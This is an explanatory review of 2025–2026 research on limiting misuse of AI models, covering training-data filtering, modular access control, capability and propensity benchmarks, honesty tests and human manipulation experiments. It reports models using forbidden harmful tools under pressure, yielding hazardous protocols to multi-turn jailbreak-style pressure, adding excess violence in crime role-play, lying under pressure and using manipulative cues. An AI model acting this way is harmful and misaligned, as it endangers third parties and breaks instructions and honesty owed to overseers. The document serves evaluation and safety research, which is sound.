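Filters miss some of the text they are meant to remove, and a model can piece together some of a forbidden subject from the text that remains. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) therefore combined filtering with active suppression. Each ordinary training step raises the probability a model gives to the word that actually comes next in a text. After every 50 of these steps, *DETER* added one step on medical text that lowered that probability instead.

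Like Rathi and Radford, they tested removing ordinary medical knowledge, so their results aren't direct evidence about weapons. The table shows results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The middle columns show how much the model's error on the correct answers to exam questions increased compared with an unfiltered model. The last column shows how much medical text it took to restore the model's predictions of medical papers to the unfiltered level.

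| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering words and phrases | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million tokens |

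Suppression made the filter about 20 times as hard to undo in the largest model. This advantage grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 4, 13.5 and then 20 times. RMU showed no such growth. Before any further training, it caused the largest increase in medical error and looked the most effective, so an evaluator who tested only the finished model would have ranked the methods wrongly. RMU lost most of its effect almost as soon as further training began.

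Despite the twentyfold difference, the amount is still small. Glarou and Jaggi note that 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's training data. The advantage also depends on the measure. When they continued training well past 2.09 million tokens and tested the models on medical questions, the suppressed model still scored below the model trained with documents filtered out, but it ended up level with the one trained with words and phrases filtered out.

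Their figure for filtering documents, 0.10 million tokens, is far below the 300 million in Deep Ignorance, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured when a model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, which it may achieve largely by picking up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a larger model could answer specific questions about a narrower subject. Resistance figures are therefore comparable only within one experiment, and a developer who quotes such a figure needs to say what the model had regained by the end.

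### One model with the knowledge and one without

Doctors and vaccine researchers need knowledge that a developer might want to withhold from everyone else. Training one large model for them and another for everyone else is very expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to get several versions of a model from a single training run. The method, GRAM, adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. Text on virology, for example, always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the network only some of the time. Much of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in that module, which an operator can switch off for most users.

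The team trained a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. With a module off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained on data filtered to remove it. Turning the four modules on or off in different combinations can in principle give 16 versions of the model. A developer who publishes a model for download could delete the sensitive modules first. In further tests, the method closely matched filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

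GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, as they would be in practice. Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training text by subject and scored each model against an ordinary one. A score of 0.5 would mean that the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. The filtered models scored 0.85 and GRAM scored 0.60. The researchers suggest that once a module starts to specialise in virology, it also absorbs most of what can be learned from the unlabelled virology text. A model that scores 0.60 still knows a good deal about the removed subjects, although part of the score reflects general language ability. The researchers haven't tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

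*Mark, Don't Erase* achieves a similar result by training one model to give hazardous answers after a special marker and to refuse without it. The operator's software writes the marker, and the model refuses a user who pastes it into a message. This changes the model's propensity but not its capability, because the knowledge stays in the model. *Mark, Don't Erase* acknowledges that someone might bypass the marker. With GRAM or two separately trained models, a user of the restricted version has much less to gain by getting past its refusals.

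### Neighbouring knowledge and defenders

Removing a subject also damages knowledge of related subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, every method raised the error on biology questions much more than on other subjects, although they wanted to keep biology. Filtering words and phrases did more than twice as much damage to biology as filtering documents. Rathi and Radford had found only a slight loss in biology from a similar method, so the amount of damage depends heavily on the details. They call filtering a "blunt instrument" because their filter selects text that is about medicine, while they want to remove text that makes a model better at medicine.

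For some subjects, a more precise filter may not help. Roland and colleagues give the example of vaccine manufacture, which draws on much of the same knowledge as developing biological weapons. Likewise, defending a computer network requires the knowledge needed to attack it. The researchers accept that when harmful and useful capabilities overlap this much, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. Filtering then takes as much knowledge from defenders as from attackers, and defenders may lose more if attackers can use another developer's unfiltered model.

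An ignorant model might also be worse at recognising danger. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model. The models also learned to refuse medical questions more reliably when the filter had removed words and phrases, perhaps because the unfamiliar words stood out. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. By analogy, a model without virology might notice that a question is about viruses but be unable to tell a vaccine researcher's question from an attacker's. It could refuse both, but it would be a poor choice for screening a laboratory supplier's orders.

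*Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censorship, describes a political risk of filtering. A filter that removes virology can also remove a historical event, and as classifiers improve, filters can target viewpoints as well as facts. Anyone who manipulates public data can also affect models without their developers knowing.

### Skills that no filter can isolate

Filtering works on virology because relatively few documents teach it. O'Brien and colleagues contrast this with other researchers' attempts to filter out toxic text, which sometimes made models easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. They suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not propensities such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which don't require any particular knowledge.

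Persuasion and programming are capabilities, but the same reasoning plausibly applies to them. In GRAM, the cyber security module learned from research papers, while most programming code stayed in the main network. A model with that module switched off would know less of the security literature but could still write software, including much of what an attacker needs. Examples of persuasion are even more widespread, because people try to change each other's minds in letters, advertisements, novels and most conversations. None of these experiments tried to remove persuasion. In the bank case, a developer could delete every fraud manual and scam transcript, and the model would still learn from ordinary fiction how frightened people behave and from business letters how a bank writes to its customers.

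## Tests that separate what models know, can do and choose to do

A developer can't filter out a model's understanding of frightened customers, so it matters how well the model can use that understanding and how often it would do so for a fraudster. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for a text message that will get a bank's customers to ring a false number, and the model writes something vague that would fool nobody. The model may be unable to do better, or it may be able to but have learned in training to give unhelpful answers to such requests. The evaluator may also have asked badly, for example by not naming the bank.

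When a model fails to write a scam message in a test, evaluators need to know why. A model that lacks the ability is of little use to a fraudster for now. If the model refused, the danger depends on whether a fraudster can get it to comply. If the request was badly worded, the evaluator has to run the test again.

### Elicitation and versions without refusals

Evaluators use elicitation to bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't show in a basic test. They can reword the request, train the model further, add worked examples, allow many attempts or supply tools such as a web browser. This takes time and money, and the right amount depends on who might misuse the model. Evaluators can stop much sooner if they are testing for misuse by a lone amateur than by a well-funded group with its own engineers. Even in a thorough test, a model may perform below its ability, so the result is only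 a lower bound on what it can do.

A developer can tell refusal from inability by testing a version of the model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Suppose this version writes a convincing scam text in 60 of 100 attempts and the released version does so in 3. Someone who stole the model or broke its safeguards could get a success rate close to 60%, while an ordinary user who simply asks would get 3%. The comparison is approximate because the two versions were trained differently, and one may be slightly better at writing.

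Outside researchers usually have access only to the released model, so they have to design tests that separate what it knows, what it can do and what it chooses to do. They can measure knowledge, refusal and the quality of answers separately. They can also give the model a tool that does the harmful work, so that the result depends on whether the model chooses to use the tool and hardly at all on its own skill.

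### FUSE: knowledge, defence and harm

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, took the first approach with 12 commercial models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi families, released between March 2023 and August 2026. They gave each model three scores for chemistry and biology.

The knowledge score comes from 3,773 multiple-choice questions with four options. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives more weight to a pattern of answers than to a simple total. The chance that a model with knowledge θ correctly answers a question of difficulty *b* is

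P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*))).

The 0.25 is the chance of guessing right. A model whose knowledge equals the question's difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time, and one whose knowledge is one unit higher about 80% of the time. Only 304 of the questions concern specific hazards, and the rest cover the ordinary science that a beginner would need first. Ranking the models on the 304 alone gives nearly the same order as ranking them on all the questions.

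For the defence score, a second AI system plays a user with a harmful aim and presses the model over five rounds in each of 298 scenarios, adapting to its replies. A language model acting as judge then rates how well the model resisted, from 0 to 100. For the harm score, each model is asked 200 separate questions, and the judge rates how complete and usable its answers are. The judge can't rate a question the model declines to answer, so Jin and colleagues always report this score beside the share of questions the model answered.

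They call the whole profile "dangerous capability", but the defence score measures the combined effect of the model's propensity to refuse and any filters the company runs around it. The table shows the earliest and latest models tested from each of three families, along with Kimi K3.

| Model | Biology questions right | Chemistry questions right | Defence | Conversation turns with no reply | Harm questions answered | Severity of answers |
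|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.6% | 44.0% | 65.3 | 0% | 100% | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.2% | 79.5% | 96.3 | 28.0% | 88.0% | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81.8% | 71.7% | 60.2 | 0% | 99.0% | 74.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.6% | 74.3% | 73.3 | 0.1% | 89.5% | 77.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.1% | 62.7% | 76.2 | 0.7% | 97.0% | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | 78.6% | 99.6 | 78.6% | 82.0% | 78.0 |
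| Kimi K3 | 86.5% | 77.5% | 95.8 | 2.3% | 95.5% | 70.9 |

The clearest comparison is between Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have similar knowledge and nearly always replied, but whose defence scores differ by 22.5 points. In one scenario, DeepSeek V4 Pro first refused a hazardous request but had supplied a complete laboratory protocol by the fifth round. Most models lost more points for producing harmful content than for failing to notice that the user was pressuring them. This is consistent with evidence from models' internals that recognising harm and refusing are separate.

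Across all 12 models, the rank correlation was 0.56 between knowledge and defence, 0.47 between knowledge and severity, and 0.33 between defence and severity. Models that knew more tended to defend better, and those that defended better tended to give slightly more harmful answers when they did answer. But 12 models are too few to establish these patterns. The 95% interval for knowledge and defence runs from 0.02 to 0.88, and none of the three correlations is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Jin and colleagues therefore claim only that no score can replace another, and pairs such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are better evidence for that than the correlations.

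Knowledge rose in every family over the 41 months, although Claude's scores in individual subjects sometimes fell between releases. Defence scores rose from 65.3 to 96.3 for GPT models and from 76.2 to 99.6 for Claude models, but no DeepSeek model reached 75. Severity did not fall in any of the three families. A newer model may therefore be harder to misuse than its predecessor but give a more useful answer to anyone who does manage to misuse it.

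A small cyber security trial showed a similar gap. Three older models each answered at least 98.7% of 75 questions correctly, but their defence scores ranged from 31.6 to 61.2. The questions were too easy to distinguish the models, so this trial can't show how knowledge and defence are related.

### Empty replies and an inflated judge

Claude Opus 4.8 returned nothing in 78.6% of conversation turns. Jin and colleagues attribute these empty replies to filtering software that removes the model's text before it reaches the user, and they count each one as a successful refusal. This is reasonable for rating the service, since the user gets nothing, but it reveals little about what the model would have done without the filter. Across the 12 models, the defence ranking closely follows the rate of empty replies, with a correlation of 0.94.

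Counting only the scenarios where every turn produced a visible reply can change a defence score a lot. Claude Opus 4 scored 89.9 overall but 69.4 in its 76 such scenarios. Opus 4.8 still scored 98.5 in its 57, so its visible refusals were strong, though the filter may have removed the conversations in which the model would have given in.

Unanswered questions also affect which model looks more harmful. Jin and colleagues multiply severity by the share of questions answered to get the expected harm per question. Opus 4.8 scores 0.82 × 78.0, or about 64, which is lower, and so better, than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 69.6. But Opus 4.8 refused only 1% of the questions in words, and the filter blocked another 17%. If the blocked answers were as severe as the visible ones, its score would be about 77, and GPT-3.5 Turbo would look safer. The score of 64 describes the service as the company runs it, while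 77 estimates the expected harm if the company changed the filter or an attacker bypassed it.

Even the knowledge score may have this problem. It counts an empty or unreadable answer as wrong, so a filter that blocked some biology questions would make a model seem to know less than it does. This might partly explain why Opus 4.8 scored lower in biology than Opus 4.5, but Jin and colleagues did not test whether it does.

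The judge, GPT-4o mini, was another source of error. Three experts in chemical and biological safety rated 50 of the conversations and 50 of the answers without seeing its scores, and they agreed closely with one another. The judge ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts, with correlations of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm, but it rated defences 23.8 points stronger and answers 18.4 points more harmful than they did. The defence error averaged 17 points on conversations the judge rated safe and 40 on those it rated unsafe, where it mattered most.

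Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores only to rank models. Even the ranking is doubtful for severity, because all 12 models fall within 8.6 points of one another and the judge, itself a GPT model, scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than other judges did. Adjusting the scores to match the experts shrinks the range to less than 5 points.

The harm questions also cover different kinds of harm unevenly. Jin and colleagues compiled them from three public tests, including one on laboratory safety, and 71 of the 200 concern chemical safety. A thorough answer to some of these would help a careful student as much as an attacker, so a model that answers nearly all of them hasn't necessarily failed. There is much stronger evidence that models differ in their defences than that they differ in how dangerous their answers are.

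### PropensityBench: a forbidden shortcut

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model will choose to cause harm when a tool supplies the skill it would need. Each scenario gives the model a job, a task and two simulated tools, one safe and one harmful, that would both complete the task. The instructions forbid using the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. Calling a tool takes almost no skill, so a model that can't attack a computer system can still choose a tool that simulates an attack.

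Every call to the safe tool returns an error, and the model learns that the underlying software is at fault, not anything it did. The model then receives up to 12 messages, each applying more pressure than the last. In one series the deadline approaches, while in others money runs short, the model faces replacement, or oversight becomes weaker. The messages also come from increasingly senior sources, starting with automated notices and ending with company executives. The run ends when the model uses the harmful tool or has received all the messages. A model's score is the percentage of runs in which it used the harmful tool.

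The benchmark has 5,874 such tasks in cyber security, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which covers acts such as a model copying itself or seizing resources. Sehwag and colleagues also ran a version in which the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name. In one scenario, they replaced a tool name that mentioned forcing privilege escalation with one that mentioned enabling direct access to logs. The tool's function and the warnings about it stayed the same.

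| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Up to full pressure, harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score under pressure, 79.0%, and gave way after about one message on average, compared with nearly six for GPT-4o. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models said no in more than 99% of cases, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain these results.

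The renaming result is the most informative because so little changed. o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3% even though it was still explicitly warned what the tool would do, so its restraint depended heavily on the tool's name sounding dangerous. An evaluator who used only openly harmful names would have called o4-mini one of the safer models, but real software seldom has such names.

Propensity also varied by subject. When the forbidden tools had openly harmful names, o4-mini used them in 4.3% of biology runs and 31.3% of cyber security runs. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that models may justify technical shortcuts more readily because so much of their training involves code, but leave the question open.

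General ability was a poor predictor of these scores. Sehwag and colleagues compared them with the models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, and found a correlation of about 0.10. The paper is inconsistent about whether abler models were slightly safer or slightly less safe. The direction hardly matters, because with only 12 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The finding does rule out the assumption that safety reliably comes with ability.

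These percentages don't estimate how often a model would cause harm in an ordinary job, where the safe tool usually works and the model can stop when it doesn't. In PropensityBench, a model that declared the task impossible received the next message anyway, so it had to avoid the harmful tool for as many as 156 turns to keep a clean record. The harmful tool was also easier to use because it needed no inputs, while the safe one needed information that the model had to gather first. This gave a less competent model an extra reason to choose the harmful tool, so the test doesn't completely separate propensity from capability.

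Newer models have replaced all 12, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The effects of pressure and naming are still worth testing in their successors, because the test design doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

### VirtualCrime: harm beyond what the task requires

Models that follow a criminal's instructions may differ in how much harm they add unprompted. In *VirtualCrime*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this by having eight models play a criminal in a text simulation. The 40 tasks included theft, kidnapping and prison breaks in places such as a hospital, a ship and a bank vault. The model playing the criminal proposed an action, a second model estimated the action's chance of success, and a third updated the simulated world, in which guards and police tried to stop the crime. The researchers told all the models that the scenario was a simulation.

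Tang and colleagues assigned the role to get around refusals. They used no further elicitation, such as outside tools or software built for the task, so they regard the ability they observed as a conservative estimate.

The researchers counted a run as excessive if the model used more force against people, or did more damage to property, than its task required. Theft requires neither, and robbery allows threats but not lethal force. A program classified the runs by looking for keywords in the model's own actions, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgment. When the researchers checked the program by hand, they found that 94.3% of the turns it had flagged were flagged correctly. Of 960 runs, 133 were excessive, and 26 of those involved lethal force or catastrophic destruction.

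Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally good at individual actions, with 85.2% and 84.2% at least partly succeeding. But Haiku 4.5 caused excess harm in 18.3% of its runs and Sonnet 4.5 in 5.0%, a statistically significant difference. Across the eight models, excess harm had almost no correlation with success at individual actions.

However, the two Claude models differed in how often they completed their crimes, with Haiku 4.5 at 62.2% and Sonnet 4.5 at only 14.2%. Sonnet 4.5's restraint may have lowered its completion rate, or the model may have had fewer occasions for violence because it made less progress. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 had closer completion rates, at 42.5% and 35.0%, but caused excess harm in 7.5% and 23.3% of runs. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that models with similar success can differ in excess harm, although the Claude pair alone would be weak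 support for this.

The most sophisticated behaviour was social. Two language models rated each run on a five-point scale. Qwen3-Max reached the top level for deception in 25.2% of its runs, but reached it for technical skill in only 3.3%. In one case Haiku 4.5 invented a driver and a taxi booking, and the kidnapping victim got into the car by herself. A language model played the victim, so this doesn't show that the trick would work on a person, which only experiments with people can measure.

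After the simulation, Tang and colleagues also showed each model the log of its own actions and asked whether it had produced three of them. Haiku 4.5 declined to answer in 91.8% of runs. Sonnet 4.5 declined in only 4.5%, but this rose to 73.2% when the researchers claimed that someone had carried out the plan in real life and that responsibility was at stake. The two models had behaved very differently in the simulation, so a model's refusal to discuss harm is poor evidence that it would avoid causing it.

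### False statements and attempts to persuade

The same confusion between "cannot" and "will not" affects tests of honesty. If a model falsely says that banks sometimes ask customers to move their savings to a "safe account", it may be misinformed or lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that many supposed tests of honesty only measure accuracy, because they compare the model's statement with the truth. MASK compares the statement with what the model says when it has no reason to lie.

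In the bank example, the evaluator would first ask neutrally whether a real bank ever makes this request. The evaluator would then have the model work for a company that profits from such transfers and answer the same question from a customer. If the model says no the first time and yes the second, it has contradicted its belief, which MASK counts as dishonest. If it says yes both times, it is wrong but consistent. "Belief" here means only the answer the model gives when it is under no pressure to give a different one.

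According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), MASK contains more than 1,500 hand-selected examples in six categories. Some test whether a model will deny well-known facts or stick to a falsehood it has already told. Others ask it to invent statistics or continue a draft that contains false claims. In one category, the instructions privately give the model the facts, so the evaluator doesn't need to ask the model what it believes.

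Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Most leading models of the time scored well on tests of truthfulness but often lied under pressure. Changing the models' internal activations, as in the steering experiments, made them more honest, which fits the view that they had the correct information available when they lied. Better knowledge of banking would not prevent such lies and might make them more convincing.

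Persuasion raises a similar problem, since an attempt can fail because the model lacks skill or because the listener is stubborn. The Attempt to Persuade evaluation, from *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), therefore scores whether the model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. A model is told to persuade a user to support or oppose a statement, including on harmful topics. An evaluator then gives each of its messages a 1 if it tries to move the user in the assigned direction and a 0 if it doesn't.

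In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the evaluation measures how often a model tries to persuade and leaves open whether it would succeed. This makes the test cheap and safe, because nobody has to expose real people to arguments for something harmful. It also separates willingness from skill, which a test of success would not do. A clumsy model scores 100% if it tries every time, while a skilled one that always refuses scores zero.

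The scoring also ignores whether the model's claims are true, so honest and deceitful arguments both count as attempts. A high score for arguing in favour of a scam would be worrying because of the topic, but it wouldn't show that the model had used manipulation.

### The dispute over intent

Each of these tests puts a model in a situation designed to produce bad behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that such designs can lead researchers to mistake obedience for intent. The paper criticises research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, but the argument applies to any test of propensity.

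Summerfield and colleagues compare that research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported that a chimpanzee called Washoe had signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously been prompting the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that some AI researchers do the same when they write an elaborate story in which a model can reach its assigned goal only by acting unethically, and then report that it did so.

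In their view, many such stories merely give a model two conflicting instructions. A model might be told to recommend the first dessert on a menu and also be told that the second is better. If it wavers between them, nobody will see a threat to humanity, but when the conflict is between finishing a task and shutting down, the same wavering looks like a wish to survive. They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone and whose performance doesn't predict his behavior offstage.

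Models' written reasoning sometimes describes deceiving the people in the scenario, which defenders of scheming research can cite as evidence. Summerfield and colleagues find this suggestive but argue that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. They want control conditions, counts of how often the behaviour occurs, and a clear statement in advance of what would count as evidence. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future systems.

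The objection applies to VirtualCrime's overall success rates, because the researchers told the models to commit crimes. It applies less to the measure of excess harm, which subtracts the harm that the task required. All eight models had the same roles and tasks, so obedience alone can't explain why DeepSeek-R1 caused excess harm almost five times as often as Sonnet 4.5. Role-play could still contribute to the difference, because models may vary in how violently they portray a convincing criminal.

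PropensityBench goes further in one respect, since its instructions expressly forbid the harmful tool. A model that uses the tool disobeys that instruction, though perhaps in order to follow another, to finish the task. Comparing runs with and without pressure, or with different tool names, provides the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. Changing the tool's name left both instructions in place, so the 43.5-point rise in o4-mini's score was a response to the name.

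These comparisons can't show that a model wanted to do harm, and Sehwag and colleagues don't assume that it did. They describe an agent that isn't malicious but takes a harmful route to complete its task. A further control, in which the forbidden tool has only a trivial drawback such as producing a report in the wrong format, would help to show how much the harm affects the model's choice. If models broke the rule against using this tool as often as they broke the rule against the harmful one, the benchmark would be measuring how weakly they follow rules under pressure. If they broke it much more often, they would be giving some weight to the harm, although too little.

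MASK's two questions rule out ignorance as the cause of a false statement, but they don't show whether the model lied to serve its own goal or because of pressure in its instructions. The Attempt to Persuade evaluation openly assigns the model a goal, so a high score shows compliance and isn't evidence that the model has a goal of its own.

Summerfield and colleagues consider a model that can scheme but has no propensity to much less worrying, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is reassuring about the model's own goals, but it does not lower the risk from a fraudster, because the model would obey the fraudster too.

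## Experiments with people: manipulation and practical help

An obedient model is useful to a fraudster only if its messages work, which can't be determined from what the model knows or writes. Manipulation succeeds when it changes what a person believes or does. A model may understand fear well and write a text message full of false urgency, and a bank customer may still delete it. A clumsier message may reach another customer on a bad day and cost her £900.

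Scoring a model's attempts to persuade, or having a second model play the victim, doesn't measure how real people react. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) calls manipulation *dyadic* because it takes two parties and succeeds only if one of them changes. The model being tested may also behave differently with simulated people. In the study's conversations about public policy, the model used manipulative wording more than twice as often with simulated participants as with real ones.

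### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. *Process harm* comes from the attempt itself, which fails to respect a person's right to make up her own mind. By their definition, every attempt causes it, even a failed one. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is against the person's interests.

A customer who sees through the fraudster's text suffers only process harm. The same is true of a customer whose bank invents a crisis to make her change a weak password, because the change is good for her. A customer who reads out her passcode to the fraudster suffers both process harm and outcome harm.

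A developer can count a model's manipulative attempts before releasing it, but the outcomes depend on who uses it and for what. Counting attempts would be enough if they reliably predicted outcomes. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to volunteers, so Akbulut and colleagues measured changes in opinion and small sums of money instead.

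### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

The team ran nine online experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Each participant rated their opinion from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject and then rated it again. In the policy experiments, participants gave their opinion of a national policy. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, £1,000 in the UK, between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

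The researchers randomly assigned people to three conditions. In the first, participants chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to push them towards one side using particular manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt. In the second, the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. In the third, participants had no AI and turned over cards that favoured one side.

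Two of the measures concerned belief. Participants who started on the opposite side to the model or the cards counted as switching if they crossed the midpoint. Those who started neutral or on the same side counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The other two concerned action. One was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. For the other, participants could donate money from their own bonus to a campaign group, stake it on their investment plan or exchange it for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements.

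The table gives the percentage of participants who showed each outcome, calculated from the study's counts.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
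| Finance: staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who showed it divided by the number who didn't. The odds ratio divides the odds with the model by the odds with the cards, so a ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards. When the model was told to manipulate, the odds ratio for switching sides was 3.44 in finance, 2.10 in policy and 1.42 in health. For strengthened views in finance, the odds ratio was 4.76, although the percentage of people whose views strengthened was only about three times as high, because odds grow faster than percentages.

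The model had less effect on participants' financial commitments than on their opinions. It significantly increased these commitments only in finance, where the odds ratio was 1.52 when it was told to manipulate and 1.38 when it wasn't. Participants staked their bonus on whatever plan they had settled on, so this measure may include people who ignored the model's advice and felt confident in their own plan.

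The differences between topics are partly due to the cards. The health cards were reviews from a focus group and strengthened the views of 58% of readers, compared with 17% for the finance cards, which were analysts' comments, so the model had a harder baseline to beat in health. Participants also rated the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive in health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious there. When given only a hidden goal, the model strengthened fewer people's views about supplements than the cards did.

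A conversation also differs from a set of cards in many ways besides manipulation. The model could answer questions and explain the funds, which may account for much of its success in finance. No group talked to a model that argued openly and honestly for one side, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call what they measured "persuasive efficacy".

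### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, each covering one outcome in one subject. British and American participants differed in only five of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to make commitments, including financial ones. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views on policy and to donate.

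These comparisons pooled the three conditions, so they show that people in different countries responded differently to the whole experiment, but not how much of the difference the model caused. The policies, funds and sums of money also varied by country. Still, a developer who tested a model only on Americans would have little basis for predicting how Indians would act on its advice.

### More manipulative cues, much the same result

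To measure how often the model used manipulation, the researchers had a second language model check the first model's replies for eight cues, including appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. They counted these cues only in the policy experiments.

The model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. The two conditions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes in policy.

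In the other subjects, the instruction to manipulate sometimes made a difference, strengthening more people's views in finance and changing more beliefs in health. Nobody counted the cues in those conversations, so the cues may have helped. The finding that the frequency of cues doesn't consistently predict success therefore doesn't show that manipulation is ineffective.

Participants changed less in the model's favour in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. The model may have appealed to fear because a participant was already resisting. Fear may also work differently in a policy debate than in a text message about a thief emptying your account.

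The cue counts are uncertain. The language model that counted the cues was correct about 95% of the time on examples that experts had labelled clearly, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on deliberately difficult ones. Such errors could hide a real link between cues and outcomes. A developer can still use the counts to estimate process harm, but needs experiments with people to estimate outcome harm.

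### What makes political persuasion work

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making a model persuasive in a larger set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and later published in *Science*. They recruited 76,977 British adults to talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which side to take and compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

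The table shows how far each change moved opinion, in percentage points on a 100-point scale. The figures come from different comparisons and overlap, so they can't be added up or treated as shares of a total.

| Change to the model or its instructions | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size but with different later training | 3.50 |
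| Choosing the most promising of several replies, open models | 2.32 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | 0.26, not significant |
| Asking for facts and evidence instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Personalising the argument | 0.43 |

Later training could therefore matter more than size. Making a model a hundred times larger, measured by computing power, would add a predicted 3.19 points, which is less than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. Among commercial models alone, size had no reliable effect, but their developers trained them so differently that an effect could be hard to detect.

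The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a listener's mind. Another model then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, as much as the older GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive system from a downloaded model, without the safeguards that companies put around their own models.

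Personalisation had surprisingly little effect. The researchers gave some models the participant's opinion and reasons, and trained others on data that also included age, party and other details. No method added more than one point. Prompts based on psychological techniques, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, sometimes did worse than the basic instruction to persuade.

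The most persuasive conversations contained many checkable claims. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among models trained by commercial developers.

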